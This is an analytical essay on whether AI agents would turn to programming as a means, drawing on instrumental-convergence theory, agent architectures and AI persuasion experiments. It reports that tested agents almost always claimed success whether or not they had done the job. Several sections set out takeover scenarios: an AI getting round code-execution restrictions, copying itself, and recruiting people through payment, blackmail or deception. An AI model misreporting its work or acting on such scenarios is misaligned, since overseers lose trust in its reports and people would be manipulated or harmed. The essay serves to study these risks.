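# Programming as a means for AI agents: why it may be convergent without being necessary

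## What is being claimed

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. It can bring about a result in three broad ways: write and run a new program, use a tool or service that somebody else has made, or get people to do the work. Some writers on the risks of AI expect almost any large goal to lead an agent to programming, because programs are easy to run, copy and reuse from inside a computer. Others answer that an agent could achieve many goals, including harmful ones, without writing any code.

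The expectation that an AI agent will turn to programming sounds odd when its goal has nothing to do with computers. *Code Generation as an AI risk setting* (Not Relevant, 2022), a pseudonymous post on the web forum LessWrong, gives the example of a robot built to bake as many pies as possible. In the usual story, the robot learns to code, finds its own source code, copies itself elsewhere over the internet and then ends the world. The post says listeners stop following the story when the robot learns to code, because baking and programming are jobs for different people, and an agent that does both seems so general that it must be a long way off.

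Not Relevant proposed replacing the pie robot with a system that writes code, since it is easy to see how such a system might copy itself. Most of the post's eleven reasons for the switch concern persuasion. For instance, software engineers already know that code does unexpected things, and officials who worry about hackers would make useful allies. Another reason given is that the ability to generate whole software projects seems "both necessary and possibly sufficient" for takeover, in which an AI wrests control from humanity, and for what the forum calls FOOM, a runaway process in which an AI keeps improving itself. The post gives no argument for this claim. In the comments, Not Relevant set the bar at a "10x" software engineer, one who does the work of ten, and admitted struggling to think of a catastrophe that didn't involve code and wasn't convoluted, though some readers offered suggestions.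 The new example makes the story easier to believe, but it doesn't explain why an agent with no special interest in software, like the pie robot, would turn to it.

Part of the puzzle has since gone away, because the same general-purpose models now give baking advice and write software. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, tracks the growth of their programming skill using figures from METR, a research group that rates models by how long their tasks would take a human programmer. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, managed tasks of about 12 hours, though METR's range for that estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. Its developer, Anthropic, has since passed on a report from the payments company Stripe that a later model, Claude Fable 5, made a change across a 50-million-line body of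 code in one day, which would have taken a team over two months by hand. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR added, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The strongest models' ability to program is therefore no longer in doubt, but this doesn't establish that an agent will use that ability or that it has to.

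### How an agent acts

Most current agents are built around a language model, which by itself only produces text. A small program around the model turns that text into actions. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) gives the core of such a program for a minimal coding agent in 18 lines. On each pass of its loop, the program sends the model its task and a record of what has happened so far, because the model keeps no memory between requests. The model replies with a tool call, for example to read a file. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and repeats the loop until the model signals that it is finished or the program reaches its limit of passes.

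*CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes one step of this cycle as **a** ~ Π(· | *I*, *o*, *h*), where *I* is the instruction, *o* is what the agent can currently observe of the computer, *h* is the history of earlier steps, and Π is the agent's policy, the rule that yields the next action or short sequence of actions **a**. Within one task, the agent can click and type, run commands in a shell (a text window for typing commands to the computer), and issue tool calls. After a screen action it gets a new screenshot; after a shell command it gets the output, any error messages and a status that shows whether the command worked.

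Suppose an agent has to rename 500 scanned invoices, changing scan_001.pdf to invoice_001.pdf and so on to the end of the folder.

To rename 500 files with tool calls, an agent needs a ready-made function that takes an old name and a new one. It fills in the first pair, reads a confirmation, and repeats this for each remaining file. It may be able to send many requests in one reply, which reduces waiting, but the model still has to write out every pair of names.

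With screen actions, the agent uses the computer as a person would. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, lists 17 such actions, including taking a screenshot, clicking at a given point, typing and scrolling. The model specifies the action and the coordinates, and the developer's software performs the click. For each invoice, the agent clicks on the file, presses the key for renaming, types the new name and presses Return. That makes 2,000 actions, not counting scrolling or screenshots to check that the clicks landed correctly. *HybridCUA* (2026) likewise argues that agents that only click and type can need long sequences of actions for file handling and repeated operations where a short program would do, and that a long sequence gives one error more chances to cause others.

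With code, the agent writes something like this:

```
from pathlib import Path
for f in sorted(Path("invoices").glob("scan_*.pdf")):
    f.rename(f.with_name(f.name.replace("scan_", "invoice_")))
```

The second line loops through every matching file in the folder, and the third renames each one. The agent runs the program once, reads the result, and perhaps lists the folder to check. The program would be the same length for 50,000 files. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives an office example of the same advantage. To check the expenses of 20 employees, an agent can make 20 round trips to the model, or write one script that makes all 20 lookups and returns only the people over budget. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) also lists batch work on files among the jobs that naturally favour a program over clicks.

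Code is optional even in this example, which suits it about as well as any could. An agent could make the 2,000 clicks, or it could look for a bulk-rename command, which many file managers have. With that command, it can select all the invoices, fill in one dialog box and finish in perhaps ten screen actions without writing any code. A small change to the task also removes much of the program's advantage. If each new name must contain the supplier's name, and only the model can make out the suppliers on the scans, the model has to look at all 500 scans anyway. Anthropic makes the general point that a script cannot skip the trip back to the model when the next step depends on the model's reasoning about the last result.

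The agent could also email a clerk and ask for the files by Friday. It would send the email with a tool call or a few screen actions, but its means of getting the files would be a person. The form of an action therefore doesn't reliably show which means the agent is using. An agent that can only click and type may still open a text editor and a shell and write a program.

Programming here covers only new code that the agent itself writes and runs. The agent's own loop and the file manager are also code, but other people wrote them. If that code counted, everything an agent does would be programming, and there would be nothing to argue about. The three lines above do count, though writing them takes far less skill than the engineer Not Relevant had in mind would have. It is easy to conclude wrongly from the usefulness of small scripts that an agent needs to be able to build whole software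 projects.

### Convergent and necessary

The argument for expecting a pie robot to program uses an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It starts from the difference between a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it helps with something else. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page that accompanies the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of plastic, which people manufacture because it is useful, not because they love making it.

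In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to reach its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values, an inference that later critics dispute. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, better reasoning and knowledge, better technology, and resources. Programming is not among them, but it is closest to better technology, where Bostrom mentions a software agent that wants more efficient algorithms so that its mind runs faster on the same hardware.

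Bostrom's qualifications matter as much for programming as the definition does. A new technology has to bring benefits that outweigh the time and resources needed to acquire it, learn it and fit it in with what the agent already uses. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own, which suggests that an agent with a good programmer on call may have little need to program. Convergence also depends on surroundings. Bostrom remarks that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people in contemporary societies, though nobody wants to do it for its own sake and it would be pointless in a society without taxes. The usefulness of code likewise depends on there being many computers that will run it.

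Necessity is a different relation from convergence. A means is necessary for a goal if every workable plan for the goal includes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes someone who ought to take a job in Alaska and can either fly there or get free passage on a merchant ship. Neither is necessary, because either would get them there, but they should take the ship because the flight would cost more than the job pays.

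Money is about as convergent as anything in human life, because it helps with moving house, getting a degree, running for office and most other things people attempt. But it is often unnecessary. Friends with a van can move a household, and somebody with a library card and a patient neighbour can learn Spanish. Money is necessary for some ends, such as paying a fine, but these are few compared with the ends it only makes easier.

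Claims of convergence and necessity require different evidence. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states that a claim of convergence concerns most cases and allows exceptions, so one agent that reaches its goal without programming does not refute it. A claim that programming is necessary for a goal is refuted by one workable plan that doesn't use it. No number of successful programs can establish necessity, because they show only that plans with code work, not that plans without code would fail.

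### Five claims

People who say that large goals lead to programming may mean any of the following, in rising order of strength:

1. Programming is useful for many goals.
2. Programming is the cheapest means for many goals.
3. Capable agents will use it.
4. Agents that lack it will try to acquire it.
5. No agent can reach a large goal without it.

Here, a large goal is one that takes many steps or many separate results, such as supplying a country with pies. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next.

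A strategy can be useful without being the best one available. Arbital gives the example of a traveller to San Francisco who could buy a plane ticket from one seller for $20,000 or from another for $400. The expensive ticket is still useful, because it beats staying at home. Arbital therefore sets a stricter test than Bostrom's definition. It counts a kind of strategy as convergent only if, for the great majority of goals (it suggests 90 per cent as an arbitrary threshold), the best plan an agent can find is of that kind. Programming easily meets Bostrom's definition. To meet Arbital's, it has to beat the bulk-rename command, the clerk and every other alternative. "Use a program" is also a much narrower strategy than "acquire resources", so it is more likely that something outside it does better.

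Even when programming is an easy way to reach a goal, an agent may not choose it. The agent may overlook the option, have instructions that forbid it, or care about something that it would damage. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes what would help an agent's goals from what the agent will pursue. He notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it. We can learn how often agents choose code only by observing agents that are free to choose their means.

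It is also easier for an agent to use a means it already has than to acquire one. The developer decides which tools a model may request, and an agent that can write good programs cannot run them if those tools don't include a place to run code. Agents that lack programming today are usually in this position. To get access, such an agent would have to ask for it, find a shell somewhere on the screen, or get around a restriction. Getting around a restriction is far more worrying than writing a script when somebody has offered a place to run it. Even if many agents accept such an offer, that is no evidence about what an agent would do without one. The pie robot is an example of an agent without access, since it began with no connection to software and had to look for one.

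Finally, programming could be dispensable even if every agent sought it out, just as money is dispensable to people though nearly all of them want more of it. The claim of necessity is about which plans exist, not what agents prefer. Not Relevant made that claim only about takeover and runaway self-improvement, so a different large goal that needs no code would refute the general claim but not the original one. It also matters who writes the code. If an agent hires a programmer, the plan includes new code that the agent didn't write. Such a plan is consistent with the claim that large goals always need new software, but it refutes the claim that the agent must write the software itself.

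## The case that most large goals lead to programming

Supplying a whole country with pies involves a lot of office work. Every morning somebody has to estimate how many pies each shop will sell, order flour and butter to match, book the vans and pay the bills. An agent could do this one message at a time, or it could write a program that does the same work each morning. The argument that most large goals lead to programming generalises from cases like this one. It has five premises:

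1. An agent that runs on a computer can write and run code without a body and without an intermediary.
2. Once a program exists, it can repeat its effect at almost no marginal cost, which is the cost of one further result.
3. Programming serves very many goals, so an agent can spread the cost of learning it across all of them.
4. Programs give quick feedback, an agent can check them, and they keep working after the agent stops.
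5. Large goals usually need many repeated or coordinated acts.

If all five hold, the plan that uses the fewest resources for most large goals will include some programming. These ideas come mostly from discussions of how an AI might improve itself, so the reasoning needs some adapting to cover an agent that writes a program to order flour.

### From self-improvement to programming

The economic core of the argument comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted, including a drive to improve themselves. A recent restatement, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), says that nobody has to build these drives in, because they follow from the assumption that a system pursues some goal rationally.

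Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. It has reason to stop people from unplugging it, since it can't win games while unplugged, and to acquire money and computing power. It also has reason to make its search for good moves more efficient. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) observes that an efficiency improvement takes effort only once, to discover it and put it in place, while the benefits last for the lifetime of the system. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that a system that improves its algorithms will have "better performance forever". This argument is very close to premise 2.

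Omohundro (2007) also mentioned programming explicitly in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, defining self-improving systems partly by their ability to "generate and execute code" for a class of problems. Using a standard formula for estimating software projects, he calculated that a million-line program would take 5,600 person-months, or about nine lines of working code per programmer per day, and concluded that people shouldn't write software at all. A later article from his company, Self-Aware Systems (2012), says that a chess robot with access to its own source code would be motivated to study computer science and compiler design.

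But Omohundro is mostly interested in the system's own code. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) has the same focus. It lists "better software" among the things an AI would want almost regardless of its final goal, and explains this as better learning algorithms and a better overall architecture. A chess robot that rewrites its search routine is changing itself. The reasoning that a one-time effort brings a lasting benefit also applies when a pie agent writes an ordering program, even though this doesn't change the agent itself.

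One objection to Omohundro makes it easier to argue that AIs would do ordinary programming. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes critics who ask why an AI would modify itself when it could make tools and leave its source code alone. If they are right, we should expect less self-improvement but not less programming, since the obvious tools for a software agent to make are programs.

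A harder problem is that a system can have all of Omohundro's drives without writing programs. On the Self-Aware Systems website, he applies them to companies, insect hives and bacteria as well as to machines, and bacteria use resources efficiently without programming. So the step from "an agent will want to be efficient" to "an agent will program" depends on facts about the agent's situation, which the premises about access, cost and feedback are meant to supply.

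Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* needs a similar extension to cover programming as a general means, which it doesn't discuss. Bostrom describes technological perfection as the search for more efficient ways of turning given inputs into valued outputs. Both an ordering program and a better oven fit that description, but his software agent, like the chess robot, only wants to improve itself. In a footnote, he lists reasons, besides the resources required, why even a superintelligent agent without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped. It might foresee no use for the technology, or have a value or commitment that rules it out. The first reason applies to an ordering program if the agent needs flour only once.

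### Getting code to run

Whether Premise 1 is true of an agent depends on what its developers allow. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, contrast two designs. A simple banking agent might have four ready-made tools, for reading a balance and for withdrawing, depositing and transferring money. A coding agent writes, runs and repairs its own scripts as it works, and can install more software as needed. The same language model could be used in either design, but in the first it has nowhere to run a program.

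Developers have good reasons to choose the first design. Each of the bank's tools can include checks that block prohibited transfers and incorrect amounts, and a shell might let the agent bypass those checks. The premise is therefore least likely to hold where mistakes would do the most harm.

Omohundro's reply, in his talk on the 2008 paper, was that an intelligent system would treat any barrier to self-modification as a problem to solve, for instance by building a second system to run the computations it can't run itself. Perhaps a very capable agent would. But the argument here is about which means takes the least effort and risk, and an agent that tries to get round a barrier has to find a way through and risks discovery and shutdown. Once we add this to the work of writing the program, using four approved banking tools may well be the easier and safer option. Omohundro's list of ways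 round a restriction in the Stanford talk also includes one that needs no code from the agent, which is that it could "hire external agents" to act for it.

### Costs that an agent pays once

Premise 2 is the strongest of the five. Copying a file takes almost no resources, and a program that orders flour for one shop can order it for a thousand. Bostrom describes an extreme physical version of this with von Neumann probes, hypothetical spacecraft that build copies of themselves from materials they find. Building and launching one successful probe would be enough to colonize a large part of the observable universe, because its copies would go on to make more copies. Programs already come close to this inside computers, where copying needs only storage and power.

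A program can process one more pie order at almost no extra cost, but the flour, the oven and the driver cost as much as before. The program also needs repair when its surroundings change, such as when the flour supplier redesigns its order form. Omohundro himself complained in the Stanford talk that software requirements change all the time, and that a tiny change can force programmers to rebuild the whole program. Capable agents make such repairs much easier than they were in 2007, but the repairs still take effort, and automating a task that changes every week may never save as much effort as it takes.

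In the same talk, Omohundro described a more general limit. A rational system has to divide its resources between acting and working out how to act better, and at some point simply acting has the higher expected value. For example, an agent with three invoices to rename should rename them directly rather than write a program to do it.

Premise 3, about the breadth of the skill, has become easier to defend. Ivanov and colleagues report that people already use coding agents to prepare taxes, create content and organise their notes. They say this is because knowledge work takes place entirely in software, such as browsers, spreadsheets and databases. "Entirely" is too strong, since a good deal of office work happens in meetings and on the phone, but enough of it happens in software for programming to be useful in most office jobs.

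Developers also train current models to program before the agent receives any particular goal, so the agent doesn't have to spend effort learning. Omohundro's chess robot would have had to learn computer science first, and whether that was worthwhile would depend on how many games it still expected to play. Bostrom's point that an agent with good expert advice may not need its own knowledge also has less force when the agent already has the knowledge.

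However, the same training also taught the model other general skills, such as writing a persuasive email, reading a contract and operating somebody else's software. If the model already has all these skills, breadth gives programming no advantage over writing a good letter, which also helps with a very wide range of goals. Premise 3 explains why the effort of learning to program doesn't rule it out, but it doesn't give an agent a reason to prefer programming.

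### What a machine can check

Programmers get unusually fast feedback. A misspelled name produces an error message within a second, and a test can show whether the program gives the right answers. An agent can try something, read the error and try again many times before a supplier answers one email. When the program works, the agent can leave it running and turn to something else.

But the computer checks the code, which isn't always the same as checking the goal. Ivanov and colleagues saw this when they built a fictional company in Odoo, business software for managing sales, stock and staff. An agent received instructions in ordinary English and could act only by writing and running code. In one task, a customer needed 40 ergonomic chairs within seven days for at most $12,000, and another needed 30 chairs within ten days for $9,000. The agent had to keep a gross margin of at least 25 per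 cent and minimise purchasing costs, without raising the list price.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent reliably scored above 80 per cent on ten easy scenarios without full documentation for the software. Results for both that model and GPT-5 broke down as the researchers added constraints. Both models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The more useful finding is that the agent could fix mistakes that produced errors, such as badly formed requests and wrong field names, but orders that broke company policy or wasted money usually produced no error.

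One policy allowed purchases only from American suppliers. The database held each supplier's address and country, but the agent wrote code that looked for words such as "American" and "Northern" in the supplier's name. The code ran without errors but picked out the wrong companies. Throughout the tests, the agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had done the job.

So premise 4 holds when a machine can check whether the agent has achieved its goal. A machine can confirm that all 500 invoices have new names, but it can't easily confirm that a purchase was wise or that a customer is satisfied. In such cases a program's ability to keep working can do harm as well as good, since a program with a mistaken rule about American suppliers would go on buying from the wrong ones every morning.

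A defender of the argument can fairly reply that other means have the same problem. An agent that emails suppliers one by one doesn't get an error message when it misreads a policy either. Poor feedback therefore doesn't count against code in particular, but it does remove one of the advantages code was supposed to have. A purchasing clerk who knows the suppliers might also notice the mistake, which the script could not do.

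### Goals that need repetition

The standard examples in this literature make premise 5 look safer than it is. Omohundro's robot has the goal of winning as many chess games as possible. Bostrom's imaginary agents count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the decimal places of pi indefinitely, or make as many paperclips as they can. These are all goals of quantity that require repetition, and calculating the digits of pi is already a job for a computer program.

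Many large goals, however, involve little repetition. Suppose an agent wants a state governor to pardon a particular prisoner. This could take years and hundreds of steps, such as reading the trial record, tracing old witnesses, finding a lawyer and drafting a petition. But most of these steps happen only once, and each depends on the results of the one before. The outcome then depends on a single decision by the governor. A program might help to search the trial record, but being able to send ten thousand petitions as easily as one would help very little, and may do harm.

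Premise 5 fails for goals like this, even though they are large in the sense that they take many steps. Other examples are getting a hesitant president to ratify a treaty and persuading a landowner to sell the last plot on a railway line. The need for coordination doesn't make the premise true here either, because a dozen people working on a pardon can coordinate by phone.

Bostrom's paper suggests one way to defend the premise. In a footnote, he considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use further resources to check the count again and again, with each test adding a little less confidence than the one before. Such an agent can turn any goal into a repetitive one, and a program is a good way to run endless tests. But Bostrom limits this to cases where the extra tests have no relevant downside for the agent and nothing else it could do has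 a higher expected value. An agent that has other work, pays for its computing time or is satisfied with a reasonable degree of certainty will stop checking.

The premise therefore covers goals of quantity, large administrative jobs and agents that never stop checking. These cases may well make up most of the large goals that people will give to agents, since repetitive work is natural to delegate. But nobody has counted them, and whether "most" is accurate in the conclusion depends heavily on how we list the goals.

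### The best plan and the workable plans

Suppose all five premises hold for some goal, so that the best plan includes programming. A mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) helps show how much follows from this. The model was meant to test Omohundro's claim that agents with very different goals will seize resources.

In their model, the universe consists of *n* separate regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action in each region, and the resources it holds determine which actions are open to it. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Technology can count as a resource, because having it makes new actions possible. The agent's utility, the number that measures how much it values an outcome, is the sum of its utilities for the final states of the regions:

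U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent follows whichever feasible strategy gives the highest total utility. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that region gives the agent the same utility.

Now suppose the agent is indifferent to a region *i*, and let *u* be the best result it can achieve in all the other regions without taking anything from *i*. Suppose it can also gain resources in *i* through actions that return more than they use, such as building solar panels that generate more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch". If those resources let the agent achieve a better result than *u* in the other regions, then every optimal strategy includes some action that gains resources in *i*, because a strategy that takes nothing from *i* can achieve at most *u* elsewhere. This still holds if the agent cares slightly about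 *i*, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose in *i*.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" describes a toy universe made of bits. The agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1 in the regions it cares about. Changing a bit uses one unit of energy, and the agent gets energy by "burning" a bit, which ruins it permanently. If there are enough zeros to change elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns all, or all but one, of the bits in the region the agent doesn't care about.

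Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't mention programming, but we can extend their model to it. Let region *i* be a computer that the agent doesn't value for its own sake, and let a working program be the resource the agent can produce there. If the program lets the agent get a better result than it could without using the computer, every optimal strategy will use the computer to gain something.

That "something" could be an existing program the agent downloads, since this also gains a resource in region *i*. The theorem doesn't distinguish between downloading a program and writing one. To conclude that the agent will write its own, we would also have to assume that no existing program would work equally well. Bostrom makes a related point about his own thesis, which lets us predict that an agent will pursue the convergent values but not which specific actions it will take to do so.

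Utility in the model also depends only on the final state, so 500 renamed invoices are worth the same whether the agent clicked 2,000 times or ran three lines of code. Saving effort makes a plan better only if the agent can use what it saves to improve some other part of the outcome. An agent that wants as many pies as possible can always do this, but one that only wants the invoices renamed may have no use for the extra time. In that case, the model implies only that at least one optimal strategy includes a resource-gaining action, not that all of them do.

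Finally, a means can be part of every optimal plan without being necessary. Suppose the pie agent could supply 60 million pies a year by writing its own programs, and at most 55 million in any other way. If it wants to supply as many pies as possible, every optimal plan includes programming. But if it only needs to supply the 50 million that the country eats, it can succeed without programming. Real agents may also fail to find the optimal plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that literal maximisation is intractable in any realistic environment, so their theorems describe what a powerful agent would do if it could work out how.

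Omohundro claims only that a system will be worse off if it acts against his drives, not that it must follow them. He calls the drives economic in this sense in the Self-Aware Systems article. For programming, the loss is how much better the agent's own program would serve its goal than the next best means, which may be a lot or almost nothing.

Sometimes the difference is large enough to decide whether the agent succeeds. If five million files have to be renamed by tomorrow morning, neither an agent nor a human clerk can do it by clicking on each one. But the agent has to write a program only if it can't find a bulk-rename command and nobody will write the program for it.

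## The case that existing services and hired people are enough

Few people who run large projects write any code. A festival director or a government minister gets things done by writing to people, paying them and using software other people made. Those who doubt that large goals lead to programming think an AI agent could do the same.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a strong version of this case in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI can act beyond its owner's servers as long as it can talk to users or reach the internet. It could get help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking people, much as some crime bosses have run their empires from prison. They think a superintelligent AI might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab".

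A crime boss, however, arrives in prison with money, a reputation and people who already owe him favours. To show that an AI could acquire supporters, Yudkowsky and Soares point to what happened when OpenAI turned off ChatGPT-4o, partly to replace it with a model that flattered users less. Many users demanded it back, although the model hadn't tried to recruit them. So people can become attached to an AI through ordinary use. But asking a company to restore a product takes a few minutes, whereas an accomplice to a serious crime risks years in prison.

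Yudkowsky and Soares are also answering how an AI without a body could affect the physical world, which is a slightly different question. Their answer includes hacking and taking control of robots, and an agent would probably have to write code for both.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumes AIs about as capable as a skilled remote worker, rather than superintelligent ones, and considers how many there would be. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the developer could use the computing power that went into training to run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware, and use promises, threats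 or deception to recruit people who would acquire servers and property for them. Karnofsky says we would worry about a comparable number of skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

These numbers could partly replace programming. One agent needs a program to process a million pie orders, but a million copies of the agent could process one order each. The agent wouldn't have to write code to copy itself, since Karnofsky expects companies to make the copies for profit. But the copies would use far more computing power than a script, because each one has to think about its order. Karnofsky's AIs would also still use code, since he expects them to trade on financial markets, research more efficient computing and look for security holes. His argument shows that they could do a great deal through people, though not necessarily everything.

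Some commenters on Not Relevant's post made bolder claims. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought the point of no return would probably come before any runaway self-improvement, and that a sufficiently charismatic chatbot would be enough to reach it once it became strategic about what it said to people. AprilSR agreed that an AI that ended the world would most likely write code, but thought a fairly general AI with no direct experience of code would still end the world eventually if people kept making it more capable. mruwnik replied that this depends on what counts as generating code, since a virus can copy itself with a function its author built in, and a program that changes anything in a computer's memory is in some sense generating code.

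### Three meanings of "without code"

To say that an agent could reach a goal without code may mean any of these:

- The agent writes no code, though other people may write some for it.
- Nobody writes new code for the goal, though the agent may use existing software.
- Nobody uses any software.

Suppose an agent has to organise a free concert for 5,000 people in a city park. If its only restriction is that it can't write code, it can email the parks department about a permit, book the bands, hire a sound company and advertise on a ticketing site. If it wants something the site doesn't offer, such as a page that assigns 200 stewards to their gates, it can pay a web developer. Human concert promoters already work like this, so the agent doesn't need to program.

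Agents have organised smaller events in much the same way. In 2025, four agents in a project run by AI Digest chose the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. The *Season 2 Recap* describes how they emailed venues, made slides and a sign-up form, and promoted the event on Twitter. On 18 June, 23 people gathered in San Francisco to hear the story. The agents also made a website, so the project may have involved some new code, but they could send emails and tweets without any.

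The agents had no voices, so telephoning a venue was a problem. In theory they could have connected speech software to an internet phone service, a small programming job. Instead, one of them asked for help, and a visitor to their group chat offered to make the call. The visitor then pointed out that they could book online. Other people coached them through the picture puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, and a volunteer hosted the event. The worst setbacks had little to do with code. One venue wanted $7,500 when the agents had no budget, and they spent four days searching for a list of 93 contacts that one of them had made up.

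The models were much weaker than today's, but a more recent agent also needed help. In March 2026 an agent called Gaskell emailed a Guardian journalist about a meetup it was organising in Manchester. *The rapid rise of social gatherings conceived and enacted by LLMs* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes the journalist's conclusion that Gaskell was not "independently capable of throwing a party". This is consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because they expect an AI to rely on people.

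One of their examples is weaker than they suggest. They mention an AI that, without even trying, caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. Walfisz (2024) reported in *Thousands go to fake AI-invented Dublin Halloween parade* that thousands of people lined a route through Dublin after a website that publishes AI-generated news announced the parade. But the site's owner later said that AI had done only 10 or 20 per cent of the work and blamed the mistake on human error, according to The Irish Post's *Website owner behind non-existent Dublin Halloween parade*. Although he had reason to play down AI's role, the crowd is better evidence that a false announcement can draw people into the street than that an AI can do so by itself.

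Suppose that nobody may write new code for the concert. The agent can no longer use its web developer, but a ticketing site, a spreadsheet and a group chat would probably be good enough. The agent would find it harder to control how hired people do their jobs. The lighting designer might program the show, and the bookkeeper might write a short script to add up the bar takings. The agent could forbid this, but it would be refusing useful help just to satisfy a definition.

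Existing software is also less likely to be enough for a larger or more unusual goal. Many companies sell software for running a concert, but probably none sells software for bringing a million people to one park by train on the same afternoon. An organiser would very likely want new software written for that, but it might not be necessary, since people held enormous gatherings before computers, using paper timetables and many clerks.

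It is much harder to say whether an AI could take over the world without anyone writing new code. Karnofsky's scenario includes research into advanced weapons and large numbers of robots, and the people or AIs doing this work would normally write code.

If nobody may use any software, the concert is impossible for the agent, because the agent is itself software. Even if a volunteer carried out its plan using only posters and word of mouth, the volunteer would have to read the plan on a screen. Anything else an agent might do would be impossible for the same reason, so this meaning can't help us predict when an agent would turn to programming.

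### Persuading people to help

An agent that can't program and has no money has to persuade people to help it. Kokotajlo's charismatic chatbot was hypothetical in 2022, but researchers have since run large experiments on how much AI systems can change what people believe and do.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation in which a model argued for a given position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, between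 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

The most effective of the eight strategies the researchers tried was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. These results suggest that an agent would lose little if it didn't write a program to collect and sort data on millions of people, though it might well write one. The researchers also estimated that a system designed for maximum persuasion would move opinions by about 16 points. They estimated that nearly 30 per cent of its factual claims would be inaccurate, which would not deter an agent willing to deceive people.

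Skilled humans do worse than AI in such conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all. In the experiments on political opinions, the AI's effect was larger by the following amounts:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|
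| Randomly chosen people | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. When 43 of them returned after coaching, with access to the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed by 4.1 points. Their disadvantage disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

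So the AI seems to have won mainly because it could write more. This may partly explain why *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pooled earlier comparisons, found almost no difference in persuasiveness between messages by language models and messages by people (0.02 on a standardised scale where 0.2 usually counts as small). An AI may not be more persuasive than a person if it writes only as much.

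An agent that needs helpers has to get people to act, which is different from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14,779 UK adults who talked to an AI about one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with talking to an AI about something neutral.

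The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between opinion change and signatures was close to zero in the first experiment, and small and not statistically significant in the second. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but it got signatures mostly from people who already did. An agent looking for helpers may therefore not need to change anyone's mind if it can find people who are already sympathetic.

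AI can also persuade people to donate small sums. In the last of the experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

A model that persuades people in one setting won't necessarily persuade them in another. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to the model, which had a hidden aim of steering them towards one option, while others read one-sided information cards. On public policy and investments, the model changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition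 or stake a small bonus. On health supplements, it had no significant effect on what people did. The results in India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every comparison.

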